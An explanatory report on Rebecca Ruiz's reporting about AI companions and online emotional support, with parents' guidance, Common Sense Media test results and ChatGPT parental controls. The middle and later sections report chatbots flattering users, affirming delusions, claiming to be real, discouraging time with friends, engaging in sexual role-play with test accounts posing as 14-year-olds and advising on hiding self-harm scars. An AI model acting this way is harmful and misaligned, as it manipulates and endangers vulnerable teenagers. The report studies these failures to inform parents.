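# Rebecca Ruiz's guidance to parents on teens and AI companion chatbots

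## Who Rebecca Ruiz is and how she came to report on AI companions

Rebecca Ruiz is a senior reporter at Mashable, an American news site that covers technology and digital culture. She reports on mental health and is particularly interested in how AI chatbots affect young people. Her work includes reporting on AI companions, chatbots that serve as a friend, partner or confidant. Some of her stories are service journalism, which helps readers act by explaining a product, a risk or a choice. Ruiz calls such a story a "utility". This account of her work is based on her interviews and other people's pages, not on the text of her Mashable articles.

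Ruiz has a bachelor's degree from Sarah Lawrence College and a master's degree from UC Berkeley's journalism school. Before joining Mashable, she was a staff writer, reporter and editor at NBC News Digital and a staff writer at Forbes, according to her biography in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *AI chatbots and mental health* (2025). An older speaker's profile, *Rebecca Ruiz*, also lists her as a former special reports project director at The American Prospect, a political magazine. Aspen Ideas' *Rebecca Ruiz*, which also dates from her earlier years at Mashable, credits her with more than a decade of mental health reporting.

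Ruiz was already a health reporter writing about life online when she began covering chatbots. On a podcast from OnePitch (2023), she discussed stories about coping with suicidal feelings, managing negative emotions online, and TikTok videos on ketamine as a treatment for depression.

Her AHCJ biography lists parenting, youth well-being, screen use and suicide prevention among her areas of expertise. She sits on the Ethical Reporting Advisory Committee of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention (AFSP). According to AFSP's *Journalists Leading on Ethical Reporting on Suicide*, the committee's seven members, all journalists, help the foundation revise its reporting guidelines and promote them among colleagues.

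In 2024 Ruiz moderated a panel on safe reporting on suicide at South by Southwest, a conference in Texas. AFSP's *Promoting Safe Reporting on Suicide at the SXSW Conference* (2024) reports the panel's advice that journalists leave out details of the method and tell readers where to find help. They should also not attribute a death to one cause, because several risk factors usually converge. The guidelines are meant to prevent suicide contagion, in which news of one death influences other people at risk to take their own lives. In a statement for AFSP's *Digital Studio Helps Journalism, Entertainment and Social Media Sectors Drive Safe Storytelling* (2026), Ruiz said that journalists often do not learn these guidelines in their newsrooms.

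The guidelines apply directly to stories about chatbots. In some of the best-known cases, a teenager who had grown attached to an AI companion died. A story that presents the chatbot as the whole explanation breaks the rule against single-cause explanations, however harmful the chatbot's replies were.

### AI companions and general-purpose chatbots

Character.AI and Replika are two well-known companion chatbots. Roughly half a billion people worldwide have downloaded chatbots designed for emotional and social support, according to Science Friday, an American radio programme. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, are designed for many tasks, from homework to computer code.

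AI companions and general-purpose chatbots use much the same technology. In *What Are AI Companion Chatbots?*, Camille Carlton, policy director at the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, classes companions as a type of general-purpose chatbot that companies usually design to simulate emotional connection and intimacy. She says a companion mirrors the user's way of talking and develops its "personality" from what the user types over time. On Character.AI, users can choose a figure from film or television, a persona based on a celebrity, or a character made by another user. The conversations include detailed descriptions of emotions and actions and can run for hours.

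Carlton also gives a commercial reason for the design, which is that keeping people in longer conversations gives the company more data to train its models. This is a critic's interpretation of the company's motives, and she cites no internal documents in her explainer to support it. Her description of Character.AI is also out of date, because the company barred users under 18 from chatting with its characters in November 2025 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

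In practice the distinction depends as much on the user as on the product. A teenager might ask ChatGPT for help with an essay and later talk to it about a broken friendship. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* notes that people now turn to widely available chatbots of all kinds for conversation and companionship. Ruiz made a similar point in a 2025 interview with Blum, in *AI psychosis*, listing friendship, advice and coaching among the things people seek from chatbots.

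Estimates of how many teenagers use AI chatbots for their mental health vary widely. *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026) says almost 1 in 5 adolescents report using them for mental health advice. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) puts the figure at nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England, with markedly higher use among marginalised and vulnerable young people. Part of the gap may come from the difference between asking about "advice" and asking about "support", since a teenager might well say yes to the first and no to the second. Neither figure counts teenagers who talk to a chatbot simply for company.

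Teenagers are still forming their sense of self and often crave social validation. PhillyVoice's *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (2026) suggests that this may make them prone to experiencing a simulated relationship as real.

Carlton tells parents to check a child's device for companion apps, monitor or block them, encourage face-to-face friendships and talk openly about the risks. She also says children can reach such chatbots through Discord, a chat service. A search of the device will find Character.AI but won't show that a teenager has begun to confide in the same assistant the family uses for recipes, so parents have reason to rely more on talking with their child than on searching the device.

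### The 7 Cups series

Ruiz's best-documented investigation of online emotional support is a five-part series on 7 Cups, a platform that offers free, anonymous chats with human volunteers it calls listeners. The platform, which the psychologist Glen Moriarty founded in 2013, also sells online therapy and has separate areas for adults and teenagers. Ruiz explained how the series came about in an interview with Blum (2024) for AHCJ, *How a Mashable senior reporter exposed hidden dangers*.

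In October 2022, several companies pitched Ruiz essentially the same service, a way to talk to somebody, feel less lonely and get emotional support. She knew of peer support specialists, who use their own experience of illness and specific training to help others, and she thought platforms offering something similar could be empowering. So she planned a practical guide to what the new platforms offered and how they worked. While looking for users to interview, she found accounts on Reddit and Medium of bad experiences with 7 Cups.

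She then found a University of California, Irvine, report noting that 7 Cups had lost a multimillion-dollar contract in California without explanation. The contract belonged to a programme later called Help@Hand, which aimed to bring mental health technology into the public system. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research's *Help@Hand Statewide Evaluation* (2024) puts the programme's total budget at about $101 million.

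The Irvine evaluators, Sorkin, Mukamel and colleagues, report in *Mental Health Services Act (MHSA) Innovation Technology Suite Evaluation* (2020) that the programme chose 7 Cups and one other company, Mindstrong, after seven qualified vendors had demonstrated their products. In 2019 the participating counties paused development work on both. Later that year 7 Cups received 30 days' notice that its contract would end "for convenience", a term that generally lets a buyer leave without proving a breach. The evaluators give no other reason.

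At first Ruiz did not expect to write a series. As the material grew, her editor suggested separate stories on teen safety, trolling and abuse, and the events in California. Another story covered why online child exploitation is so hard to fight. She found some sources by searching social media for people who had publicly described problems. Others had been involved with 7 Cups, wanted it to succeed, and were sad or frustrated about what they had seen there.

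To test the sign-up process on 7 Cups, Ruiz opened so many fake accounts, some as an adult and some as a minor, that she lost count. She also learned that people on the platform had told vulnerable users to kill themselves.

C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that brings cases against technology platforms, published a summary of the series. The summary mentions abusive chats about sexual acts and fetishes, and a 14-year-old girl who sent explicit photos of herself to a 42-year-old man. He had posed as a 15-year-old boy and urged her to leave her family and join him in another state. The firm has an interest in the matter because it seeks clients in such cases and its founder, Carrie Goldberg, was one of Ruiz's sources.

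A local court report supports much of that story. Butler Eagle's *Butler man sentenced for sending sex videos to girl* reports that a 43-year-old man was sentenced to one to two years in prison after posing as a 15-year-old to a 14-year-old girl in Texas and urging her to leave home. The girl's age, the false identity and the plan to bring her to another state all match. The man's age differs by a year, which the months between the offence and the sentencing could explain. The article names Pinterest, Instagram and Textnow among the services the two used but does not mention 7 Cups, so it does not confirm where they met.

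Other journalists examined how people become listeners on 7 Cups, and their findings fit with Ruiz's. A joint investigation by the Toronto Star and the Investigative Journalism Bureau described a 10-minute quiz and volunteers as young as 15. The journalist Lauren Krouse applied to be a listener and was accepted after typing gibberish in answer to open-ended questions. When she tried again later, the process took three minutes. Krouse described the test on a podcast with Ruiz, which the host, Lisa Marie Bobby, summarises in *Are You Being Scammed by Your "Online Therapist"?*. Bobby is a psychologist who runs her own counselling practice, and her page is openly hostile to 7 Cups, but Krouse ran the test and anyone could have repeated it.

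Supervision after sign-up was also light. The Mozilla Foundation quotes 7 Cups as saying that it generally does not monitor chat transcripts, although it may review some for quality or safety.

These findings show that an adult could pose as a minor on 7 Cups, that becoming a listener required very little, and that serious abuse took place. The accounts don't include an estimate of what share of conversations went wrong, and the researcher Amit Baumel reported in 2015 that some users were satisfied with the support they got from volunteers. The missing estimate matters less to a parent than to a regulator, because a teenager in distress may come to serious harm from one encounter with the wrong stranger.

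### Why free platforms check less

Ruiz gives an economic explanation for the weak checks. Emotional support companies want contracts with insurers, employers, and the employee assistance programmes through which employers offer counselling to staff. A company needs a very large number of users to attract these buyers. Every check at sign-up turns some people away, so a company that wants to grow quickly has a reason to verify less.

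When Ruiz compared platforms, she could not open one fake account after another elsewhere, which she attributed to most of the other platforms charging users. "If you're free, anybody can walk in the door," she told AHCJ. Payment ties an account to a card or a contract, so it partly serves as an identity check, even if the company never intended it to.

Some of the Irvine data are consistent with this account. Sorkin and colleagues studied apps comparable to 7 Cups and Mindstrong and found that few people opened one again after the day they downloaded it. A company in that market has to keep finding new users to hold its numbers steady, so any obstacle at sign-up would hurt it more. Still, the explanation is a reporter's inference from how several companies behave, and the interview contains no company records to prove it. Payment is also a weak safeguard, because it shows only that somebody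 has a card, not how that person will treat a 14-year-old.

Ruiz told AHCJ that she appreciated the companies' attempt to fill a gap, since good, affordable care is hard to find and not everybody needs or wants therapy. But she objected to the assumption that a well-meant product must be safe: "No matter how noble the intentions are, it's still the internet." She was most concerned about young people who badly want to connect with someone who cares about them, and she thought it unfair that they must look for help in "a digital landscape that wasn't built for their safety". She also described the field as largely unregulated, which she thought leaves few ways other than journalism to hold the platforms accountable.

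That reasoning applies only in part to AI companions. The two markets already overlapped when the Irvine team drew up its list of 20 comparable apps, which included Replika. The three apps with an AI chatbot had more downloads on average than the rest, though the evaluators warned against reading much into three apps. Many companion apps are also free to download, so a child can start using one as easily as Ruiz did with her fake accounts.

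AI companions pose a different danger from 7 Cups, where a parent had to worry about who the listener was. The risk lies in what the software replies, how long the exchanges go on and how attached the teenager becomes. There is no stranger at the other end, so vetting volunteers would not make an AI companion safer.

In September 2025 Ruiz spoke on an AHCJ panel about chatbots with the psychiatrists John Torous and Keith Sakata. In January 2026 she took part in a session on youth mental health at CES, the technology trade show in Las Vegas. Her CES biography, *Rebecca Ruiz*, lists her particular interests as AI chatbots and youth well-being, and the role AI might play in mental health treatment.

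## The warnings of 2025: signs of unhealthy attachment and advice against use under 18

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide that February at age 14. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had paid to license the company's technology. According to Greenfield (2025), in *The dangers of AI companions*, the main allegations were that a chatbot drew the boy into abusive and sexual exchanges over ten months, that his personality changed drastically, and that he came to prefer the bot to the people in his life.

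In January 2026, before the claims went to trial, Character.AI and Google agreed "in principle" to settle several lawsuits by families. They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) reports that the court filings contain no admission of liability. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the matter. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases.

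No court has found that the chatbot caused Setzer's death. JURIST notes that he had been struggling with his mental health, and the suicide-reporting guidelines that Ruiz helps to promote warn against naming a single cause. The lawsuit still brought AI companions to many parents' attention and changed what child-safety groups told them.

### Advice before April 2025

Common Sense Media (2024), an American nonprofit that rates films, apps and other media for families, responded to the lawsuit by urging caution. Its founder, James Steyer, told parents to talk openly with their children about the risks, monitor their conversations with chatbots and make sure they understood how the tools work. He also warned against letting children put too much trust in a product that companies market as a friend or therapist.

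By February 2025, Common Sense Media had a separate parents' guide to AI companions, which it recommended while endorsing a California bill on companion chatbots (Common Sense Media, 2025). Neither statement told parents to keep everyone under 18 away from AI companions.

Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, made a broader argument that month in *The Dangers of AI Companions for Kids* (2025), an episode of the podcast Keen On America. She said companies offer companions as a cure for loneliness, but the companions continue a problem that a decade of screens created. They follow the business model of social media, in which people get something free and the company profits by holding their attention and collecting their data. Companions collect more intimate data because people confide in them.

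Bernstein thinks children are especially easy to hook because they readily treat things as human. A companion may speak in a human voice, tell stories about its life and send messages saying it misses the child. Because it also adjusts to whatever the child wants, classmates start to seem like hard work. Bernstein acknowledged that the research was only beginning, but said early results suggested people feel better while talking to a companion and worse once offline.

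She was less sure what a safe companion would look like. She suggested a limit of perhaps 15 minutes a day, or a plainer assistant that doesn't pretend to be human. But she doubted that a better business model would be enough, since a child might still prefer a perfectly accommodating bot to other children. If she is right, removing every sexual or violent reply could still leave parents with this problem.

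Bernstein, who had organised a symposium on the subject, told The Setonian in *Companion or computer?* (2025) that parents were "not aware of this at all." Seton Hall Law School lists a Mashable article, "Why experts say AI companions aren't safe for teens — yet", beside the event. The listing names no author, so it does not show that Ruiz wrote the article.

### The April 2025 risk assessments

The advice became much stricter on 30 April 2025, when Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) recommended that no one under 18 use Character.AI, Nomi, Replika or similar products. It announced risk assessments that rated these products "Unacceptable" for minors. The assessments were structured tests in which reviewers posed as teenagers and rated the chatbots' replies for harm. Common Sense Media worked with Brainstorm, a Stanford University lab for mental health innovation that the psychiatrist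 Nina Vasan founded and directs.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI shows the method most clearly. Testers opened accounts modelled on 14-year-olds, 17-year-olds and adults, and talked to companions by text and voice. They looked for sexual misconduct, violence, manipulation, misinformation, verbal abuse, bigotry, and encouragement of drug use or self-harm.

The safeguards sometimes worked. Character.AI's companions refused many sexual prompts from the teen accounts, usually gave a suicide hotline or another suitable reply when a tester plainly mentioned self-harm, and corrected false claims about vaccines. But when some testers switched from text to voice, the restrictions on teen accounts seemed to disappear, and companions engaged in explicit sexual role-play with an account modelled on a 14-year-old.

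Companions also missed less obvious signs of distress. One tester described hearing voices, not eating and going on an extreme cleanse. The companion had shown some concern earlier but became enthusiastic about a camping trip away from other people. Another companion supported a supposed 14-year-old who had decided to drop out of school. On every test account, companions repeatedly claimed to be real or to have feelings, although they also said many times that they were not human.

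In *Kids and teens under 18 shouldn’t use AI companion apps*, Duffy describes a tester who told a Replika companion that friends thought the tester talked to it too much. The companion replied that the tester shouldn't let other people's opinions decide how much the two of them talked.

The companies responded differently:

- Character.AI told Duffy that it had not seen the full report and had declined to fill in a form asking for proprietary information. It said that its controls were imperfect but improving, that teenagers used such platforms in "incredibly positive ways", and that it hoped the testers had spoken to some of them.
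- Alex Cardinell, whose company makes Nomi, also thought that children should stay off it and all other conversational AI apps. He supported stronger age checks as long as they protected privacy.
- Replika did not reply to a request for comment, though it says its platform is for adults only.

The advice to keep minors off the apps conflicted mainly with the policy of Character.AI, the only one of the three that admitted teenagers at the time. Nomi and Replika did not allow minors, but a child could get in by entering a false birth date. Common Sense Media asked for stronger age assurance, meaning a more reliable way to establish users' ages than asking them.

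The published examples are alarming, but they do not show how often an ordinary teenager would get such replies. Testers who set out to provoke failures will find more of them than someone chatting about school. In *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* (Sanford, 2025), Vasan said the harmful behaviour appeared so quickly that it was probably not rare. That is a reasonable inference, but the assessment of Character.AI gives no failure rate to check it against. The assessment also states that a companion encouraged Setzer to take his own life, which was the lawsuit's claim. The organisation that published the assessment was campaigning for new laws on companions at the time.

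The recommendation rests only partly on a failure rate. Common Sense Media accepts that a companion might ease loneliness, help a teenager rehearse a difficult conversation or encourage creative writing. But it objects that the same character will follow the user from a helpful subject to a dangerous one, so a parent can't allow only the helpful uses. The organisation is also unconvinced by the research on loneliness. One study that companies often cite lasted a week, and loneliness followed a similar pattern in a control group without a companion.

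Vasan, too, wanted more studies before deciding whether the apps suit children, and expected time to reveal more benefits as well as more harms. Advising against use under 18 is a sensible precaution given this evidence, but nobody has yet shown that most teenagers who use a companion come to harm.

### Signs of unhealthy attachment

The current version of Common Sense Media's *Parents' Ultimate Guide to AI Companions and Relationships* repeats the advice against use under 18, but it also recognises that many teenagers will already have started. It tells parents to watch for a child who:

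- prefers the companion to friends, or spends hours alone talking to it
- becomes distressed when separated from it
- develops romantic feelings for the character
- shares deep secrets with it, or discusses problems with nobody else
- withdraws from family, school or favourite activities, or shows changes in sleep or mood

The guide's reasons to act include a teen feeling closer to the AI than to real people, turning to it instead of to people for support, becoming secretive about it, or strongly resisting using it less. They also include worsening depression or anxiety and any mention of self-harm or hopelessness. In a crisis, the guide directs American families to call or text the 988 lifeline.

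The guide says there is no formal long-term research on addiction to AI companions, though it likens over-reliance on them to patterns in studies of internet addiction. This lack of research makes it hard to assess the guide's claim that males are two to five times more likely to develop problematic reliance on companions. Poor sleep, falling grades and withdrawal can also accompany depression in a teenager who has never used a companion. A parent who notices these signs has good reason to ask what is going on, but shouldn't assume that a chatbot is the cause.

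### How many teenagers use companions

In July 2025 Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reported that 72% of American teenagers had used a companion at least once. The figure comes from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, which surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 that April and May. According to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), 719 of them came from a panel recruited by probability sampling and 341 from a panel that was not. The survey is nationally representative only after weighting, which is common but leaves more room for error than a fully random sample.

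Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* puts regular use at 52%, counting use a few times a month or more, which is a low threshold for a habit. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* presents the figure as a share of companion users, but slides by Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, give it as a share of all 1,060 respondents.

Among users, 34% had felt uncomfortable with something a companion had said or done, which is roughly a quarter of all the teenagers in the survey. The figure doesn't measure how serious the incidents were, and Axios quotes the organisation's warning that teenagers who report no discomfort may not recognise inappropriate content.

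The 72% depends heavily on what counts as a companion. Robb's slides in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* give the wording that respondents saw, which defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want." Its examples included chatting about the day, talking through feelings and role-playing with fictional characters. It excluded homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that only answer questions.

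A teenager who talks to ChatGPT about a bad day could reasonably answer yes or no. Axios took the definition to include ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers use them for company, while Futurism took it to exclude general-purpose chatbots. Robb told Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, that he wondered whether some respondents had confused the two kinds of product, though he thought the true number was still large.

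For a worried parent, the 33% of all respondents who had used a companion for social interaction or relationships is a more useful figure than the 72%, which is not the share of teenagers on Character.AI, Replika and similar apps. The 33% covers friendship, romance, emotional support, role-play and practising conversation. Among users, 80% spent more time with real friends than with companions.

Common Sense Media's use of the term also widened during the year. In April it suggested in its assessment of Character.AI that a standard AI assistant might be less risky for a teenager who wanted a non-judgemental listener. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that their son had gone from using ChatGPT for homework to confiding in it, and that it had validated his most self-destructive thoughts.

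Three weeks later Robbie Torney, who runs the organisation's AI programmes, told a US Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT counts as an AI companion when people use it for emotional support. Under this wider definition, deleting the companion apps is not enough to follow the advice. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025) also reports tests of Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram and WhatsApp, in which only about 1 in 5 conversations that clearly involved suicide or self-harm led to an appropriate crisis response.

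### Ruiz on intensity, secrets and feedback loops

In her interview with Blum for the Association of Health Care Journalists, Ruiz also treats the relationship as more important than the type of product. She gave the interview after writing about AI psychosis, an informal name for delusions or paranoia that appear alongside intense chatbot use. Her remarks are about users in general rather than teenagers, and several of her examples, such as business ideas and AI boyfriends, come from stories about adults.

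She began with the "quality and intensity" of the relationship, whether the person treats the chatbot as a friend, a partner or a coach. One measure is how many hours a day someone talks to it. Where time is not a good measure, she suggested looking at what people tell the chatbot, especially whether they share secrets they keep from everyone else, which she called "a red flag".

That warning sign needs careful interpretation in teenagers. Klein reports that 12% of companion users said they used one because they could say things they wouldn't tell friends or family. Respondents could choose only three reasons, so the real share may be higher. Teenagers keep plenty of things from their parents, and Common Sense Media itself sees a possible benefit in their being able to raise subjects with a chatbot, including sexuality, that they are not ready to discuss with people they know. A secret is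 more worrying when it concerns danger or despair, or when the teenager confides only in the chatbot.

Ruiz then explained how such a relationship can distort what a person believes. While reporting another story, on why people shouldn't use ChatGPT as a therapist, she had discussed feedback loops with a source. The process has several parts:

1. The user anthropomorphises the chatbot, which means treating it as if it were a person.
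2. The user brings a belief to the conversation and, through confirmation bias, gives more weight to replies that support it.
3. The chatbot affirms the belief in an authoritative tone.
4. The user returns with more confidence, and the next reply builds on the last.

Chatbots contribute to unhealthy attachment through sycophancy, their tendency to agree with and flatter users. Common Sense Media traces this tendency to training, in which developers adjust language models toward replies people prefer, and people tend to prefer replies that match their views. Companion apps may strengthen it by letting users vote messages up or down.

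Sycophancy can be unpleasant. When testers asked Character.AI's companions to be brutally honest and swear at them, almost all the companions readily produced abuse, which was still a way of giving the testers what they had asked for.

Long conversations make the problem worse. Ruiz, summarising a New York Times investigation of ChatGPT, said that a factual mistake early in an exchange can become the basis for everything that follows. When the user tries to check whether the idea is true, the chatbot may insist that it is sound. Torney added that safety instructions can lose their effect as a conversation grows, because the accumulated text crowds them out of the model's working memory.

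At Bernstein's symposium, Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology described a related loop, in remarks quoted by The Setonian. A companion's replies reinforce what users want to hear, so they stay online longer. Ruiz was explaining how a false belief grows stronger, but a teenager could easily have the habit Carlton described without any delusion, and that is probably the more common problem for parents.

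Later research supports the mechanism Ruiz described. Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* (2026) describes a study of 19 transcripts in which chatbots affirmed users' mistaken beliefs and offered comfort without criticism. The transcripts can show how a spiral develops, but the sample is far too small to estimate how common spirals are.

### AI psychosis and the experts Ruiz consulted

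The warning signs in Ruiz's story, as Blum summarises them, include abrupt changes in behaviour, such as skipping meals or missing work. Other signs are grandiose or novel beliefs, too little sleep and withdrawal from other people. For a teenager, the equivalent of missing work would be missing school. Common Sense Media's guide also lists lost sleep and withdrawal, but not grandiose beliefs, which are a reason to seek medical help promptly.

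Ruiz wanted to correct two misunderstandings. She said experts do not believe that AI by itself causes psychosis, though one psychiatrist told her it could "supercharge" an existing vulnerability. She also said that a person who shows signs of psychosis after long, intense conversations about big ideas will not suddenly develop schizophrenia.

She described consulting three people for the story, each with a different kind of knowledge. The first was a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who had written on X that he had already admitted 12 people to hospital that year for AI-related psychosis. The interview doesn't name him, but he is almost certainly Keith Sakata, whom AHCJ lists as a psychiatry resident at UCSF and who joined Ruiz on the association's panel that September. He could describe how patients looked when they arrived and what had made them vulnerable,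 but he could not tell from 12 admissions how common the condition is or whether those patients would have fallen ill anyway.

Ruiz had previously interviewed Darlene King, an expert on mental health technology at the American Psychiatric Association, about therapists who use AI to take notes during sessions, including the ethics and privacy of the practice. King could place the reports in the context of her profession and its use of technology, though no cases of her own come up in the interview.

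Etienne Brisson founded The Human Line Project, which connects people who have had delusions while using chatbots. This had happened to a member of his family, and he had spoken with others who said it had happened to them. He knew how the experience feels to the person and the family, and that people recover. But people who contact a support group are not a representative sample of chatbot users.

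None of the three could supply the number Ruiz most wanted, that of people who rely on a chatbot as they would on a therapist. She told Blum that the data did not really exist and that much of the evidence was anecdotal, including Reddit threads. She mentioned 1% of users only to illustrate that even a small proportion would mean a great many people.

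## Conversations, parental controls and what parents can see, late 2025 to 2026

In November 2025, Common Sense Media extended its warnings from companion apps to the general-purpose chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It called them unsafe for teenagers' mental health support and told parents not to allow that use (Common Sense Media, 2025).

### The November 2025 tests

Common Sense Media ran the tests with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm lab, its partner in the April assessments. According to Klein (2025), the work took four months and thousands of exchanges. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) lists the versions tested:

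- ChatGPT-5, on teen accounts with parental controls switched on
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, without teen protections, because its maker, Anthropic, requires users to be over 18
- Gemini 2.5 Flash, on teen accounts with parental supervision switched on
- Meta AI, running on the Llama 4 model, on teen accounts

The scenarios covered 13 conditions, including anxiety, depression, eating disorders and psychosis. Testers sent some prompts as single messages. They also held long conversations in which symptoms emerged gradually, because teenagers often approach a problem indirectly.

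The chatbots did much better on single messages than in long conversations. When a tester plainly mentioned suicide, they generally gave crisis resources and urged the user to tell a trusted adult, a clear improvement on earlier versions. In long conversations, they often missed signs of illness spread over several messages.

*AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a summary from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that ChatGPT gave a tester advice on covering up cuts and scars from self-harm, and that Gemini's teen version encouraged dangerous behaviour after a tester described symptoms of psychosis. Claude was better than average at connecting symptoms across messages, but at first it treated signs of bulimia as a physical illness.

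These results show that the chatbots gave unsafe replies, but the testers did not study long-term outcomes for teenagers who receive such replies. Common Sense Media also says that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, but in its own survey that was roughly the share who had ever tried an AI companion.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since, so the findings may not apply to their current chatbots. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections and study tools for users aged 13 to 17. In a more recent test, the institute sent more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT, about half before the launch and half after.

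The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play but still talked like a friend when testers treated it as a person. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to give one in more than a quarter of such cases.

The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, a year after Common Sense Media had rated it "High Risk" overall. The stricter rating does not prove that ChatGPT became more dangerous, because the 2026 assessment combined the general tests with mental health tests that had already led to the worst rating in 2025.

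### Talking with a teenager

Common Sense Media, the Jed Foundation and the Child Mind Institute all tell parents to start by asking questions. The Jed Foundation works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults, and the Child Mind Institute specialises in children's mental health. The advice that follows comes from these organisations rather than from Ruiz.

Common Sense Media suggests asking what the teenager likes about the companion and how it makes them feel, to find out what need it may be meeting. The Jed Foundation's *Why Your Teen Shouldn’t Be Using AI Companions* suggests more direct questions, such as whether the companion sometimes seems real and whether it has ever said anything "creepy or strange". It also suggests that parent and child look at the companion together. In the Child Mind Institute's *AI Chatbots and Teens*, the psychologist Megan Ice recommends asking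 what was helpful, what was unhelpful and how the teenager's friends use chatbots, a question that may be easier to answer honestly.

All three organisations want teenagers to understand that chatbots are designed to agree with them. Annie Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told the Child Mind Institute that "by design it will always agree". That is too strong, since the chatbots in these tests refused some requests. A teenager who has seen a refusal may dismiss the whole warning. A parent can say instead that a chatbot's approval is poor evidence that an idea is good. Dave Anderson, a psychologist at the Child Mind Institute, thinks most teenagers already know that chatbots flatter them, so a parent could start by asking what the teenager has noticed.

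The organisations disagree about whether teenagers should stop using companions. The Jed Foundation wants companions banned for minors and advises young adults to avoid them too. Common Sense Media also advises that no one under 18 use them. The Child Mind Institute sets no such limit. It sees possible benefits in creative work and in exploring identity, and Ice says that simply telling teenagers "Don't do this" does not work well. That claim is plausible, but the institute cites no trial to support it.

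Advice about teenagers who already use a companion varies less than the headlines suggest. Common Sense Media recommends that parent and child make a plan together to cut down gradually. In the meantime, it suggests time limits, regular check-ins and no use in private spaces. The Jed Foundation accepts parental controls or removing the app, provided the parent explains that the aim is to protect the teenager, not to punish them.

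The difference matters when the teenager wants to keep using the chatbot. A parent who follows the Child Mind Institute can allow some use while encouraging independence, for example by asking the teenager to draft a difficult message before consulting a chatbot. A parent who follows the other two organisations works towards getting the teenager to stop. A ban gives the teenager a reason to hide their chatbot use, which leaves the parent knowing less about it. Allowing use is also risky, because the teenager may turn to the chatbot in a crisis and get a poor response.

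The stricter advice is reasonable for companion apps, and parents can act on it. It is much harder to apply to ChatGPT, because parents cannot block conversations about feelings without also blocking homework help. They have to rely on their teenager's cooperation, and therefore on talking with their teenager.

Common Sense Media advises professional help when a teenager shows depression, withdrawal or deep emotional reliance on a companion, and suggests a school counsellor as a first contact. The Jed Foundation also lists frequent headaches or stomach aches, changes in appetite and greater irritability as signs, though here too a chatbot may not be the cause. It tells teenagers in a mental health crisis to leave the chatbot and contact a trusted adult or a crisis line staffed by people, and directs American families in immediate danger to call 911.

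### What ChatGPT's parental controls do

OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, shortly after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a plan to let parents link their accounts to their teenager's and to alert them if the system detected "acute distress". The parent has to set up an account, and the teenager has to accept the link. Without the link, the teenager still gets the teen protections, but parents receive no alerts.

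The main controls, based on OpenAI's descriptions, the institute's tests and InternetUA's *Батьківський контроль у ChatGPT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Engadget guide, are:

- **Sensitive content:** A filter reduces material such as graphic or sexual content. It is on by default, and the teenager cannot turn it off.
- **Quiet Hours:** The parent can block access to ChatGPT at chosen times. This setting is off by default.
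- **Features:** The parent can switch off voice conversations and image generation, and can manage whether ChatGPT remembers earlier chats.
- **Study Hours:** New chats start in a tutoring mode at set times. The teenager can leave it by deleting the "@study" label from a message.
- **Safety alerts:** OpenAI can notify the parent by text message, email or app when its systems flag certain dangerous topics.

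The alerts first covered suicide, self-harm and violent activity. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that OpenAI said in July 2026 it would also notify linked parents when a teenager broke its rules on violence. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI added eating disorders to the alerts and said it limits what it shares with parents, so an alert does not give a parent the whole conversation.

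### Whether the alerts work

The institute's testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent account. They then posed as teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert, although the danger was explicit from the first few exchanges and one supposed 14-year-old asked for a plan to end her life.

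The longer tests did produce alerts, but only four. Before the August launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from an account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged that 541 of the prompts called for crisis resources. The parent account received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, 450 prompts from a second account produced two more alerts, both within an hour, but neither gave the time of the conversation that triggered it.

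The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a single message. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months could disclose suicidal thoughts for the first time without a parent receiving an alert.

OpenAI disputes the finding. It told the institute that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and it added this requirement to its help page after reviewing a draft of the report. The company says in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that most of the testing may have ended before the controls were active.

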